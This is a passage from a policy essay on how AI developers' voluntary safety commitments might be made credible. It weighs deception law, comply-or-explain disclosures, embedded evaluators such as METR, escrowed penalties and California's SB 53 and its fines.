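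Deception law is better at enforcing accurate statements than safe conduct. A company that promises to pause, and later announces that it won't, has probably deceived nobody unless it never meant to keep the promise. Vague aims carry even less legal risk, and Anthropic describes its new safety goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Companies can avoid the law altogether by saying nothing, which may be one reason so many scored zero on the security of model weights.

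An industry body could make it harder for AI developers to stay silent about whether they follow its recommendations. British listed companies must state each year whether they have followed a code of corporate governance and explain any departure from it. If AI developers published similar statements, each would remain free to ignore the recommendations, but a false statement could lead to FTC action. To keep the antitrust risk low, the statements should be public and cover past conduct.

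A contract with an evaluator adds an outside check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving the access Amodei promised in September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR may publish its findings and that Anthropic cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

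The first results of this arrangement, on 5 November, show both its value and its limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Disagreeing publicly on such a sensitive point shows that METR is doing more than endorsing Anthropic. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

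The concern about antitrust law is reasonable, and it is also a reason to use evaluators. Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to show one another their research plans, but an evaluator can look at several companies' plans and report only its conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluator's judgement. Anthropic has compared this arrangement to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners answer to the government, which can order a bank to change its practices. An evaluator such as METR can publish its findings but can't order a company to act on them.

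Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no set standards for what evaluators may see and how they should report it. With that much at stake in the partnership, Accenture may find it harder to be blunt than a nonprofit with other sources of income would.

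Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by developers. But companies do not yet make structured claims that anybody could cleanly verify, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Industry bodies could help by publishing a brief that sets out standard wording for a safety claim, which would restrict nobody and give every evaluator the same thing to check.

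The contract could also contain a penalty. A developer might deposit $50 million with a trustee and forfeit the money if the evaluator found that it had released a model before finishing its tests. This would be a strong signal to rivals in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that made the deposit alone would only guarantee its own loss. It would want its rivals to make deposits first, and if each developer made its deposit in exchange for the others', they would have an agreement between competitors.

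A law can impose the penalty on every developer at once. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer may amend its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages these risks. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for AI also call for published frameworks, and Anthropic and GovAI both trace these requirements partly to the companies' voluntary policies.

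SB 53 does not make every safety promise enforceable. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. A company can therefore publish its ambitions in a voluntary policy and limit its legally required framework to commitments it is willing to have enforced. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of the substance to the developer, including how strict its thresholds are.

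The fines are also small beside the cost of a long delay. In the earlier example of a two-month wait, a developer that could gain $60 million by going ahead would be $20 million better off doing so even if all the others waited, and $60 million better off if it expected them to go ahead too. A $1 million fine would not change its decision in either case, unless the attorney general could prove dozens of separate violations or the developer feared the publicity more than the fine. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion.

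For cheaper safeguards, California's law could provide much of the assurance that a binding industry rule would. A developer that copies a recommended test into the framework the law requires it to publish takes on a duty to the state without promising its competitors anything. Competitors can see that the developer could be penalized for ignoring its framework, which makes them more confident that it will run the test. But the same penalty gives a developer a reason to leave the test out if it thinks it may later want to skip it.
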